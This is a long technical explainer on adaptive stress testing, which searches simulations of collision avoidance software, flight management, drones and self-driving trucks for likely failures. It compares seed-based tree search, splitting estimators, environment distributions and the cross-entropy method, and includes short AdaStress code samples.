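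The formula in step 3 is the upper-confidence rule. A new seed has n = 0, which makes the second term infinite, so the search tries it immediately. The term then shrinks each time the search picks that seed. Suppose the root of the drone's tree has had 100 visits. One seed, with a gust of 1.2 metres, has 20 visits and an average reward of −19.0, and another, with a gust of −0.3 metres, has 4 visits and an average of −19.8. With c = 1 their scores are −18.5 and −18.7, so the search picks the first. With c = 5 their scores are −16.6 and −14.4, so it picks the second. The right c depends on the scale of the rewards. Lee and colleagues used c = 100 in a problem whose best rewards were between about −2,200 and −1,400.

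The algorithm has to store the best run separately because the tree does not record rollouts, and Lee and colleagues expect the best run to come from a rollout. The averages wouldn't reveal it either, because a seed that led to one failure and 19 harmless runs can have a mediocre average.

Each iteration of the tree search takes one reset and one run, and the replay of a good beginning is the first part of that run. The tree search therefore requires no more simulation per iteration than Monte Carlo sampling. Its bookkeeping takes some extra time, so comparing the methods by computing time is fairer than comparing them by number of runs.

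For the drone, the tree can learn little about the first gust from a single harmless run. The total reward of such a run is −15 plus the sum of g − g²/2 over its gusts g. The best first gust is 1 metre, which improves the average by only half a point over no gust. The nine random gusts that follow add noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a seed needs about 54 visits before the standard error of its average falls to half a point.

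The same formula guides the search towards ten gusts of 1 metre, the harmless run that scored best with a bonus of zero. A large bonus does not help until a run has failed. Giving the miss distance more weight solves this. If each metre counts 1.5 points, the best gust becomes 1.5 metres, and the rewards for harmless runs guide the search directly towards the most likely failure.

MCTS-SA assumes that every new seed produces a different disturbance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that their disturbances are continuous, so no two draws are the same. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) uses the algorithm to plan stress tests for computer chips, where the assumption fails. Each 32-bit seed selects one of 4 voltages, 6 current levels, 3 temperatures and 4 durations. That makes 288 combinations, so about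 15 million seeds produce each one. After 20 new seeds at a node, there's about an even chance that at least two produce the same test, in which case the search splits its visits between the duplicates.

The success rate still rose from 20% in the first 500 iterations to over 54% in the last 500, where success meant wearing a chip enough to measure one kind of ageing without destroying it through another. But there were only 288 options, and listing them directly would have avoided the duplicates. Seeds are more useful when the simulator's random draws are hard to list.

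### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

The ACAS X study is the main evidence that the seed search works on a real system. Lee and colleagues defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the separation at the closest point. Every aircraft carried the collision avoidance software, and each simulation ran for up to 50 one-second steps.

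The seeds controlled the pilots' acceleration, climb or descent, and turns when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. Everything else was deterministic. The sensors had no noise, and each pilot obeyed a first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The search could therefore find failures caused by the pilots' random maneuvers, but not failures caused by a bad measurement or a pilot who ignores the instruction altogether.

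| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | 100, from a model built on radar data | 100, with aircraft on a circle heading for its centre |
| Search iterations per situation | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Situations where the search found a near mid-air collision | 18 | 25 |

The higher rate with three aircraft doesn't measure how much a third aircraft raises the risk, because the circle was set up so that all three would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened, and the search had half as many iterations. The 18% is the share of starting situations in which a search that was trying to cause a collision succeeded, not the probability of a collision. Lee and colleagues point out that in the other 82 situations, nobody knows whether a collision was impossible or the search missed it.

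Most of the failures had several causes. In one two-aircraft case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded. That pilot then followed the instruction to climb, but was now below the other aircraft, and the two were turning towards each other. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the response delay left too little time, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the run. In other cases, a pilot flew against the instruction during the delay, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered this last kind of failure even rarer in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft.

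The three-aircraft search found a weakness in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one climbing and the other descending. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the software told all of them to follow the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without using that knowledge, which is a good test of the method.

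A comparison with Monte Carlo sampling helps show how much of this comes from the tree search rather than from running thousands of simulations. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop for 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they plot results for times of up to about 2,500 seconds. The tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, reaching roughly 15% of encounters, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any of the plotted times.

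Tree search clearly won this comparison, but both methods had to work from the same 100 fixed starting situations, and in many of those a collision may be nearly impossible. Lee and colleagues also cite Federal Aviation Administration figures for a later version of ACAS X, with near collisions in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in a dataset from the same radar-based model. At that rate, Monte Carlo sampling with a new starting situation for every run would produce about one failure in 5,700 runs. This is a rough estimate, because the simulators may differ and the dataset may weight its encounters. The result supports using tree search to examine a given encounter, but it is weaker evidence that Monte Carlo sampling could not find any near collision in the same time.

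The tree was probably shallow. With 2,000 iterations and about 320 seeds at the root, each first seed got six visits on average, enough for only two seeds at the next step. If the visits were spread evenly, the tree would reach three or four of the 50 steps, and random seeds would fill the rest. The upper-confidence rule makes the search go deeper along promising branches, but Lee and colleagues don't report how deep.

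### Flight plans that break a trajectory predictor

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the seed search to software that was not reacting to anything. A flight management system guides an airliner along its route, and its trajectory predictor converts a flight plan into a detailed path. The team tested a predictor still in development for a commercial system. They looked for turns where the arc length in the output differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius.

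Each seed produced one waypoint and the wind there. The simulator used normal distributions to sample the waypoint's direction and distance from the previous waypoint, and the wind's direction and speed. The distance between waypoints had a mean of 50 nautical miles and a standard deviation of 30. An expert set the waypoint figures, and the wind figures came from weather data. Each plan had 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles.

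The predictor needs a complete plan, so it can't compute a miss distance for a plan that stops at the third or fourth waypoint. Moss and colleagues let the tree search build the whole plan from seeds, ran the predictor once at the end, and passed the score back up the tree. They also changed the rollouts so that halfway through each one, the search used the best seed found so far instead of a random one. This makes sense in their simulator because the distribution never changes, so a seed that gave a short leg and a certain wind gives the same leg and wind anywhere in the plan. In a simulator whose draws depend on the state, the same seed could produce something different at each step.

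Their miss distance was 100 × log(10 / largest mismatch in feet), which is zero at the failure threshold of 10 feet and negative beyond it. They chose the factor of 100 so that the log-likelihood would not dominate the score. The reward for a harmless plan was the log-likelihood minus the miss distance. For a failure, they multiplied that difference by 100.

Because the bonus multiplies the score instead of being added to it, a failing plan whose score is still negative ends up with a score 100 times worse. Under the study's distributions, an average plan has a log-likelihood of about −240, so a failure needs a mismatch of roughly 110 feet before its score turns positive. A failure with a mismatch of 20 feet scores far below a typical harmless plan. The reward therefore suits a search for severe failures but steers the search away from mild ones.

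The team compared four methods, each with 5,000 runs of the predictor. The first sampled real routes from a navigation database, and the second used Monte Carlo sampling from the distributions above. The third was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the best runs so far. The fourth was the tree search.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure at run | Mean miss distance | Lowest miss distance | Likelihood of failures relative to Monte Carlo |
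|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | none | 560 | 411 | none |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 5 | 128 | 407 | −1,128 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 626 | −1,077 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Tree search over seeds | 4,394 | 61 | −923 | −1,148 | 13.1 |

Moss and colleagues define the last column as one mean log-likelihood divided by another, but a ratio of logarithms could not be as small as 10⁻¹⁶¹ here. The values make sense as a ratio of likelihoods, and Moss and colleagues describe them that way in the text, where they report that the failures found by the tree search were about an order of magnitude more likely than those found by Monte Carlo sampling.

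The tree search made the predictor fail in 88% of its runs, against 0.1% for Monte Carlo sampling. It behaved much like Monte Carlo sampling until about run 500, and then in nearly every run it returned to failures it had already found. Many of the 4,394 failures are probably close copies of one another, since Moss and colleagues say that some differ only slightly. The count therefore measures how well the search exploits a failure it has found, and is a poor guide to how many separate faults the predictor has.

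Finding the first failure at run 61 instead of run 128 is also weak evidence, because luck could easily explain the difference. The study reports one experiment per method, and with a failure rate of 0.1%, half of all Monte Carlo experiments would need more than about 690 runs to find their first failure. The problem is also easier than the drone's, since failures were common enough for plain sampling to find five. In the drone problem, 5,000 random runs have a 0.5% chance of finding any.

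Many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, but Moss notes that duplicates did not always cause a failure and that the neighbouring waypoints also mattered. Only the tree search found failures in which the waypoints were close but not identical. In one, two waypoints about 486 feet apart made a turn continue about 3 nautical miles past its end.

It's less clear whether an airliner would ever receive such a plan. The sampled real routes produced no failures, and their lowest miss distance of 411 corresponds to a mismatch of about two inches. The software fault is real, but its importance depends on how often pilots or dispatchers enter waypoints that close together, which the normal distributions were not built to estimate.

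### What seeds cannot reach

Seed search works best when a failure builds up from several moderately unusual draws. About one seed in 15 gives the drone a gust of 1.5 metres or more, so the search can find each part of the failure separately. It can't build up to a failure that needs a single gust of 5 standard deviations at one particular step. Such a gust has a probability of 2.9 in 10 million, so the search needs about 3.5 million draws on average to find one. A search that sets disturbance values can try 5 metres directly.

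Progressive widening makes this worse. If the gust has to come at the first step, the algorithm with the ACAS X settings would have to visit the root of the tree about 110 million times before it had tried 3.5 million seeds there. Larger values of k and α add new seeds faster but leave fewer visits for each one.

The number of random values per step also matters, because a seed fixes them all together. The search can't keep a useful wind value and redraw only the sensor error. Suppose a failure requires a normally distributed disturbance to fall between 1.4 and 1.6 standard deviations above its mean. About one seed in 38 does this for a single value, but only about one in 3 billion does it for six independent values at the same step. Few failures need such precision, but the probabilities also multiply under looser requirements. About one seed in 63,000 puts all six values more than 1 standard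 deviation above their means.

This also limits how far the search can improve a failure it has already found. To reduce a gust from 1.8 metres to 1.6, the search has to draw new seeds until one gives a suitable value, and the rest of the run may then no longer lead to the failure. If the later draws depend on the drone's state, their old seeds may now produce different gusts.

Finally, there may be too few seeds for any of them to produce a rare failure. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the expected number of whole-run seeds that cause it is 0.43, and there's about a 65% chance that none does. An engineer could then run every seed, which would take 136 years at one second per run, and see no failure even though the system can fail.

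Per-step seeds mostly avoid this limit, because ten 32-bit seeds allow 2³²⁰ different runs. Each step still has only 4.3 billion possible gusts, so the strongest one available is typically about 6.2 metres. Longer seeds remove the problem in both cases. Lee and colleagues allow for this by defining a seed as a list of integers, but the simulator has to use every integer in the list. A generator with a large internal state does not help if the function that sets its seed accepts only 32 bits.

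### Estimating the failure probability from seeds

An engineer can't use a tree search to estimate how likely failure is, because the search chooses seeds based on their scores. In the flight management study, 88% of the search's runs failed, although the true failure rate was near 0.1%. Monte Carlo sampling with whole-run seeds gives an unbiased estimate, but for the drone, a margin of plus or minus 10% would take about 370 million runs.

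Splitting methods need far fewer runs and still work with seeds. They divide the way to failure into levels, such as increasing amounts of drift, and estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, describe a simple version with fixed levels, which they use to study rare breakdowns in wireless networks:

1. Start a fixed number of runs and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends.
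2. Save the state of every run that reached the level.
3. Pick from the saved states at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many runs as before. Continue each one with fresh randomness to the next level.
4. Repeat up to the failure level, then multiply together the fractions of runs that got through each stage.

*Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives an example with three stages of five runs each. If two, three and then two runs get through, the estimate is 2/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.096.

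López and Azarbahram require a simulator that can restart from an intermediate state and continue each restart with new, independent randomness. Per-step seeds make this possible even if the simulator can't save its state, because the engineer can replay the stored seeds up to the level and then switch to new ones. The new seeds must be drawn uniformly, regardless of the score, so that the continuations follow the environment distribution and the product of the fractions estimates the true probability. Splitting favours promising runs by copying them, but dividing by the number of runs at each stage corrects for this.

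The saving can be large. López and Azarbahram approximate the relative variance of the estimate by adding up (1 − p)/(pM) over all stages, where M is the number of runs in a stage and p is the fraction that get through. Suppose the engineer divides the drone's failure into six stages of 1,000 runs each, and about 10% of the runs get through each stage. The relative variance is then 6 × 9/1,000 = 0.054, which is a standard error of about 23%. This takes at most 6,000 runs, even if each one replays from the start. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. The approximation ignores the history that copied runs share, so the real error will be somewhat larger. Repeating the whole procedure several times is a good way to measure it.

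The result depends heavily on the measure of progress. For the drone, drift alone is not ideal, because a drift of 9 metres after six gusts is much more dangerous than the same drift after nine. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the rare event depends on unlikely timing and a measure that ignores the timers does not help. If no run gets through some stage, the estimate is zero, which an engineer could mistake for evidence of safety.

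Splitting can't help with the single 5-metre gust either. There are no intermediate levels between an ordinary gust and that one, so the last stage is as rare as the failure itself, and the engineer still needs millions of draws.

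## Writing the environment distribution and counting what it costs

Before a search can set a gust directly, the engineer has to define what a gust is, how large it can get and how likely each size is. This takes one line for the drone, but for a simulator with traffic, weather and several sensors it can take longer than running the search. Many engineers use seeds to avoid this work, though seeds save less of it than people expect.

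### What the engineer has to write

The engineer starts by listing the random quantities. The search can vary only what is on the list, so if the drone's list contains gusts but no position errors, the search will never find a failure that starts with a bad position fix. The engineer then gives each quantity a range, and a range that is too narrow can rule out failure altogether. Ten gusts that each push the drone at most 1.4 metres can't move it 15 metres, however long the search runs.

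Deciding what each disturbance depends on takes the most thought. A disturbance can depend on the simulator's state (sensor errors grow with distance), on other disturbances at the same step, and on what happened earlier. Adaptive stress testing treats the steps as independent once the state is known, so if strong gusts tend to last several steps, the state has to include the previous gust.

Finally, the simulator's code has to accept each value in place of its own random draw. In NASA's AdaStress, the engineer pairs the name of each variable with a distribution in an environment object, and the step function receives the chosen values. For the drone:

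```julia
gusts = AdaStress.Environment(:gust => Normal(0.0, 1.0))
AdaStress.environment(sim::DroneSim) = gusts

function AdaStress.step!(sim::DroneSim, x::AdaStress.EnvironmentValue)
    sim.drift += x[:gust]
    sim.steps += 1
end
```

Each entry in the environment object has its own distribution, so two entries are independent unless the engineer replaces them with one distribution that produces both. Suppose a custom `WindModel` produces a `Wind` with an along-track and a cross-track part. The solver works with plain lists of numbers, so the engineer also has to write functions that flatten a `Wind` into a list and rebuild it:

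```julia
AdaStress.flatten(d::WindModel, w::Wind) = [w.along / d.sd1, w.cross / d.sd2]
AdaStress.unflatten(d::WindModel, v::Vector{Float64}) = Wind(v[1] * d.sd1, v[2] * d.sd2)
```

Dividing by the standard deviations puts all the numbers on a similar scale. The solver may also limit these normalised values. AdaStress's Q-learning solver, which learns a table of good actions, allows values from −3 to 3 by default, so it would never try a 5-metre gust.

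An engineer can get the distribution in four main ways.

| Source | Work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert guess | A few numbers per variable | Little evidence for the spread, the extremes or the dependence |
| Model fitted to recordings | Months of data, then filtering and fitting | Covers only the conditions in the recordings |
| Sensor specification | One formula from a requirement | Limits the size of errors, but usually not how long they last |
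| Learned world model | A large dataset and a training run | Copies the safe endings in its data, and often has no usable density |

### Expert guesses

An expert who assumes independence has few parameters to guess. The crosswalk pedestrian described earlier has six random numbers per step, so independent normal distributions centred on zero need six standard deviations. Allowing the six numbers to depend on each other adds 15 correlations, and allowing dependence between steps adds more. Few experts could say how a pedestrian's sideways acceleration should correlate with the car's velocity error, which is probably why so many studies set that correlation to zero.

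Physical limits are easier to guess. A vessel's engine and rudder restrict its speed and turn rate, so a truncated normal distribution, which is cut off at a lower and an upper limit, suits both. Scenario languages such as Scenic let an engineer write these guesses down faster, by describing a scene as a short program with random positions and conditions. The engineer still has to decide, for example, whether the car ahead is 10 to 20 metres away or 10 to 50.

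Sometimes engineers can only guess at the distribution. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that new types of aircraft may have flown too little for anyone to fit a model, so engineers have to rely on expert knowledge.

### Models fitted to recordings

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, describe what fitting a model requires. Their model, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, covers roughly the last minute before two aircraft pass each other. It supplied the starting positions and the pilots' random manoeuvres in the two-aircraft ACAS X search.

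The team collected nine months of data from more than 120 radars, about 24 million flight hours. A coarse filter found 5,156,995 candidate encounters. They then removed poor tracks, pairs in which both pilots were flying by sight without air traffic control, formation flights, parallel landings and encounters in special-use airspace. That left 411,867 encounters, or 8% of the candidates. They deleted points with impossible values, such as ground speeds above 800 knots, and smoothed the tracks. The radars scanned each aircraft only every 5 to 12 seconds, so the team filled in the tracks to give one point per second.

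Each of these steps affects what a failure search can find later. The altitude reports came in 100-foot increments, so the team smoothed them using a bell-shaped window with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. This smoothing reduces a five-second burst of climb to about 13% of its peak rate, so short, sharp manoeuvres are probably too rare in the model. But the ACAS X simulator left out the early traffic alerts that discourage pilots from making such manoeuvres, so it's hard to say whether sudden dives are too common or too rare overall.

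The model has sixteen variables, of which only the climb rate and turn rate of each aircraft change every second. The team divided each of these four variables into nine bins, which gives 6,561 combinations. A complete table of transition probabilities between combinations would contain about 43 million independent probabilities, and the team had only 20 million one-second data points. They instead used Bayesian networks, which specify the variables that each variable directly depends on. A nine-bin variable that depends on two other nine-bin variables requires only 648 probabilities. One network sets up the encounter, and another advances it one second at a time.

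A model that works well for random sampling may still need changes before a search can set its values. This model sets any climb rate between −400 and 400 feet per minute to zero, to stop level aircraft from drifting. If the search sets a climb rate of 200 feet per minute, the log-likelihood is minus infinity because the model never produces that value.

The recordings also limit where the model applies. They contain few, if any, unmanned aircraft. Some of the pilots were probably responding to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X replaces, and Kochenderfer and colleagues could not remove this effect because the radar data don't show which aircraft had TCAS. Related Lincoln Laboratory models also have gaps. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) says that one radar-based model has a floor of 500 feet above the ground, which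 excludes most small drones. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) says that the models do not represent where or when the recorded traffic flew.

Fitting models like these often takes hundreds of thousands of flight hours and high-performance computing, according to *Benchmarking the Processing of Aircraft Tracks with Triples Mode and Self-Scheduling* (2021). Many of the aircraft models are public, so the next team to test a collision avoidance system has almost no modelling work to do, but a team testing a harbour ferry may have to build its own models.

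### A specification as an upper bound

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided measuring anything. They ran adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck, where it found simulated collisions that Monte Carlo sampling missed. The disturbance was an error in the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. Real sensor errors are skewed, expensive to measure and different for every hardware configuration, so the team wrote down the errors that a safety requirement would tolerate. They used a normal distribution with a mean of zero and standard deviations that grow with distance:

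σ_x = 0.02x + 1 along the road, and σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2 across it.

If the distances are in metres, the simulated sensor error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the requirement makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The distribution also stays valid when the manufacturer changes the sensor.

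This argument holds for the size of the errors but leaves out their persistence. In the drone example, suppose the same gust repeats at all ten steps. Each gust still has a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the total drift now has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the failure probability rises from one in a million to 6.7%. Similarly, a miscalibrated sensor that is wrong by the same amount at every step could meet the truck's requirement and still be much more dangerous than it appears in the simulation. The requirement would have to limit constant offsets as well as the spread.

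The bound also works in only one direction. A simulated collision doesn't prove that the real truck is unsafe, because the collision may depend on errors that the installed sensor never makes. The team did not study the gap between simulation and reality.

### Learned world models

A driving world model is a neural network that takes the current scene and a planned path and generates what happens next, usually as video. It learns how other road users behave, so nobody has to write distributions for their behavior by hand. But it learns from recorded drives, which almost always end safely.

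*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect with 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Starting half a second before the collision, two existing models rarely generated a crash: Vista did in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In the others, the camera car slowed down against its instructions, the gap stopped closing, or the other vehicle swerved or vanished. A failure search using such a model would keep steering towards collisions that the model fails to generate.

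The researchers trained their own model on a mixture of routine driving and accident videos, and it generated the crash in 86 of the scenes. On ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection, it generated a crash 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the other two models. That seems a good tradeoff for finding failures. But crashes made up about 40% of its training clips before the team rebalanced them, so its crash rate is not a reliable estimate of the real-world probability of a crash.

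A world model can also accept a value without giving its likelihood. The new model lets the user prescribe the path of another vehicle or a pedestrian, and in tests on 158 scenes the generated video followed the prescribed sideways movement closely. But the model doesn't output how likely a real driver would be to take that path. Models of this kind make video by removing random noise step by step, and calculating the probability density of the finished scene takes a lot of computation. An engineer can sometimes search over the noise instead, because its distribution is known.

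### What seeds save

*NASA's fmdtools-AdaStress integration* is a worked example of a seed interface. It connects AdaStress to a simulated water pump, and its step function sends the pump a seed. The function must then return a log-likelihood, and a comment in the code reads "needs to return a probability from somewhere". Here the pump model can provide one because its components record the densities of their random draws.

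What the engineer has to supply depends as much on the goal as on the type of action.

| | Seeds, any failure | Values, any failure | Seeds, most likely failure | Values, most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution for each random quantity | Yes | No, ranges are enough | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood of each disturbance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code that accepts values | No | Yes | No | Yes |

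If the adversary controls seeds, the engineer doesn't have to write code that accepts values, but still has to write the distribution. An engineer who only wants to find some failure can use a less complete distribution with values than with seeds. Koren and colleagues write that adaptive stress testing "requires accurate models of all actors in the scenario", and this applies whether the adversary chooses seeds or values.

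Leaving the distribution inside the simulator is also risky, because someone may have written it years ago for a different purpose, and an engineer who only passes seeds may never read it. Setting values at least forces the team to look at every distribution once.

### How much an error matters

If the drone's gusts have a standard deviation of 1.2 metres instead of 1, the failure probability rises about 37-fold, to 3.9 in 100,000. Near the original value, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the probability by about a quarter. An engineer who measures 200 gusts knows the standard deviation to within about 10% (with 95% confidence), so the failure probability could be anywhere from 7 in 100 million to 8 in a million. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of two takes about 2,200 gusts. For a rare failure, the uncertainty in the distribution can easily be larger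 than the sampling error that a better estimation method removes.

The most likely failure is less sensitive. If every gust is 20% stronger than the engineer thought, it is still ten gusts of 1.5 metres. It changes only if the engineer misjudges how strong the gusts are relative to each other. If the last gust has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the other nine have 1 metre, the most likely failure has nine gusts of 1.15 metres and a final one of 4.6 metres.

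The shape of the distribution can matter even more. The table compares two ways of drifting exactly 15 metres under three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Log-likelihoods are again relative to a windless run.

| Distribution of each gust | Ten gusts of 1.5 m | One gust of 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −11.25 | −112.5 |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | −21.2 | −21.2 |
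| Student's t with three degrees of freedom (heavier tails still) | −23.6 | −10.8 |

Under the normal distribution, the drone's most likely failure comes from a steady wind. Under Student's t, a single extreme gust is about 340,000 times more likely than the steady wind. A few weeks of ordinary weather contain almost no gusts large enough to distinguish the two distributions, so most engineers pick the normal distribution out of habit, and that choice determines which failure they see.

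A shortcut in the reward can have the same effect. In their pedestrian example, Koren and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the mean after adjusting for spread and correlation. For a normal distribution, half the square of this distance equals the log-likelihood lost relative to the mean. As written, their formula omits the square. The drone's penalty would then be 15 for any set of downwind gusts that add up to 15 metres, so the reward does not favour the steady wind.

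Assuming independence can make failures look either too likely or too rare. If a pedestrian's accelerations are independent and centred on zero, a jerky walk that alternates between speeding up and slowing down is exactly as likely as a steady sprint with accelerations of the same size. Real people rarely move so jerkily, so the model makes failures with jerky motion look too likely and those with smooth motion too rare. For the drone, a moderate correlation of 0.5 between each gust and the one before raises the failure probability to about 1.6 in 1,000, roughly 1,550 times the figure for independent gusts.

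The same happens between actors. If two pedestrians each step into the road in 1 of 1,000 runs, assuming independence gives a one-in-a-million chance that both do so in the same run. But if both are responding to the same green light, they might nearly always step out together. Conversely, two drivers who can see each other will avoid swerving into the same gap more often than independence implies. Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model generates two aircraft together, because a controller may have spoken to one or both pilots, while its uncorrelated models generate each aircraft separately.

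A search for likely failures also tends to find the places where the distribution is wrong. Random sampling rarely visits a small region to which the model gives too much probability. A search heads straight for it if a failure lies there. Lee and colleagues looked for near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. In many of them, an aircraft turned while climbing or descending very fast, which they judged to be very rare in practice. Yet the example they show of this had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, by far the highest of the three they describe in detail. (The runs start from different situations, so the densities are only roughly comparable.)

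Rarely observed situations are another likely source of such errors. The Lincoln Laboratory model adds one to every count so that no transition is impossible. If the recordings contain only 20 examples of some combination of climb and turn rates, and nine bins could follow it, each bin that never did still gets a probability of 1 in 29. That hardly matters in random sampling, but an adversary could choose these transitions at every opportunity.

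This suggests a way to focus effort on the parts of the distribution that affect the results. The engineer can begin with a rough distribution, run the search, and ask someone who knows the field to look at the failures. If a failure depends on an absurd disturbance, the team improves that part of the distribution and searches again. This method can't reveal failures that the distribution makes too rare, so the team should also try a version with heavier tails and more persistent disturbances.

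### When the disturbance is text

Some autonomous systems plan with a language model or take their instructions in words. For these systems, a disturbance can be a reworded instruction, an irrelevant sentence or an error message from a tool. *ICR-Drive* (2026), for example, changes the wording of the instructions to a language-driven car while keeping the road and traffic fixed. It's hard to say what p(x | s) means when x is a sentence.

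Adaptive stress testing uses the density both to exclude absurd disturbances and to rank the rest. Tests of language models often do these two things separately. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts changes to a problem into seven families, such as paraphrases and contradictory instructions, each with five levels of severity. A generated test must also pass an acceptance check for its family. A paraphrase, for example, must preserve the meaning and every quantity. Without such a check, a search would quickly turn to changing what the user asked for, because that is the easiest way to make a planner "fail".

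*ReliabilityBench* (2026) scores the severity of a rewording by adding up a weight for each type of edit. Swapping in synonyms scores 0.1, and also reordering text and adding distractions raises the score to 0.2. A search could subtract a multiple of this score from its reward to look for the mildest rewording that causes a failure. This would find the mildest failure rather than the most likely one, since users may well send rambling messages full of distractions more often than carefully chosen synonyms.

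Tool errors are easier because they have real probabilities. The same benchmark sets a chance of failure for each tool call, such as 5% to 10% in its light setting. At 10%, each additional error makes a run nine times less likely, so the search would look for the smallest number of errors that breaks the planner. This again assumes independence. Three errors in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the calls are independent, but close to 1 in 10 if a single outage causes all three.

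A language model could also score the text, since it assigns a probability to every token, but longer texts nearly always score lower. At an average log-probability of −2 per token, a 20-token instruction is scored as about 500 million times less likely than a 10-token one, even if users write both every day. The score also depends on the model's training text, which may be very different from what passengers say to a car.

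Counting real messages is probably the better option for a system that already has users. The engineer sorts logged instructions into types, uses each type's frequency as its probability, and applies an acceptance check to the exact wording. If 40 of 10,000 logged instructions contradict themselves, choosing that type lowers the log-likelihood by 5.5, about the same as a gust of 3.3 metres, so the search can compare contradictory instructions and bad weather on one scale. If the log contains no contradictory instructions, the engineer can use an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for their probability, which means that choosing one lowers the log-likelihood by at least 8.1.

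## Searching over disturbance values

With an explicit distribution and a simulator that accepts values, the search can set the drone's gusts directly. It can reach the most likely failure, ten gusts of 1.5 metres, in a single run. That failure has a log-likelihood of −11.25, compared with an average of −13.6 for the attempts of the best-of-ten seed search. For a real system, however, nobody knows the right gusts in advance, so an algorithm has to find them, and some algorithms get to 1.5 metres no sooner with values than with seeds.

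### When values beat seeds

Disturbance values give a solver no advantage over seeds if it would behave exactly the same when given an arbitrary label in place of each value. For example, a gust of 1.5 metres might become item 4127 and one of 1.6 metres item 88.

Monte Carlo tree search with sampled actions is such a solver. It still draws each gust from p(x | s) and doesn't use the gust's size in its visit counts or averages, so strong gusts occur as often as they do with seeds. Searching over values helps only if the solver moves its proposals towards values that worked, treats nearby values as similar, or learns which value suits which situation.

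*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) illustrates the difference. They tested a neural network that steers a taxiing Cessna from camera images in a flight simulator. At each step, the search chose how much any pixel could change and in which direction to push the steering. A verification tool then computed the most damaging image within that limit, so a single number specified each disturbance. The table gives the log-likelihood of the failure each solver found when pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.035.

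| Values on offer at each step | Tree search | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −148 | −197 |
| 4 | −214 | −253 |
| 6 | −250 | −167 |

The sets of four and six values both included the original two, so the failure that scored −148 was always available. Tree search did worse with more values because each one was a separate branch, and trying one branch gave it no information about the others. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the total reward of each action, so a result in one situation also changes its predictions for similar ones. It did best with six values, but took 24 to 36 hours, while tree search took one to six. These are single runs, and the −253 in the middle row suggests that luck had a large effect, so I would put more weight on tree search's steady decline than on the exact gap between the two methods.

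The packages offer both kinds of solver. SISL lists two policy-gradient methods and the cross-entropy method for POMDPStressTesting.jl, alongside tree search and random search. NASA's AdaStress has Q-learning and soft actor-critic as well as tree search.

### Moving the proposals towards failure

The cross-entropy method draws disturbances from a proposal distribution and shifts that distribution after every round. For the drone, the proposal for each gust starts as the environment distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One round then works as follows:

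1. Draw 1,000 runs from the current proposals.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the largest drift, or every run that reaches 15 metres if there are more than 100.
3. Weight each of these runs by its likelihood under the environment distribution divided by its likelihood under the proposals.
4. Move the mean of each gust's proposal to the weighted average of that gust in these runs.

Apart from sampling noise, the mean gust goes from 0 to 0.56 metres in the first round, then to 1.05, 1.52 and 1.56. The four rounds take 4,000 runs in total. The mean ends slightly above 1.5 because the method moves it towards the average failure, which overshoots the line by about 60 centimetres. Step 3 gives more weight to runs that are likely under the environment distribution, which stops the proposals from moving to needlessly strong gusts.

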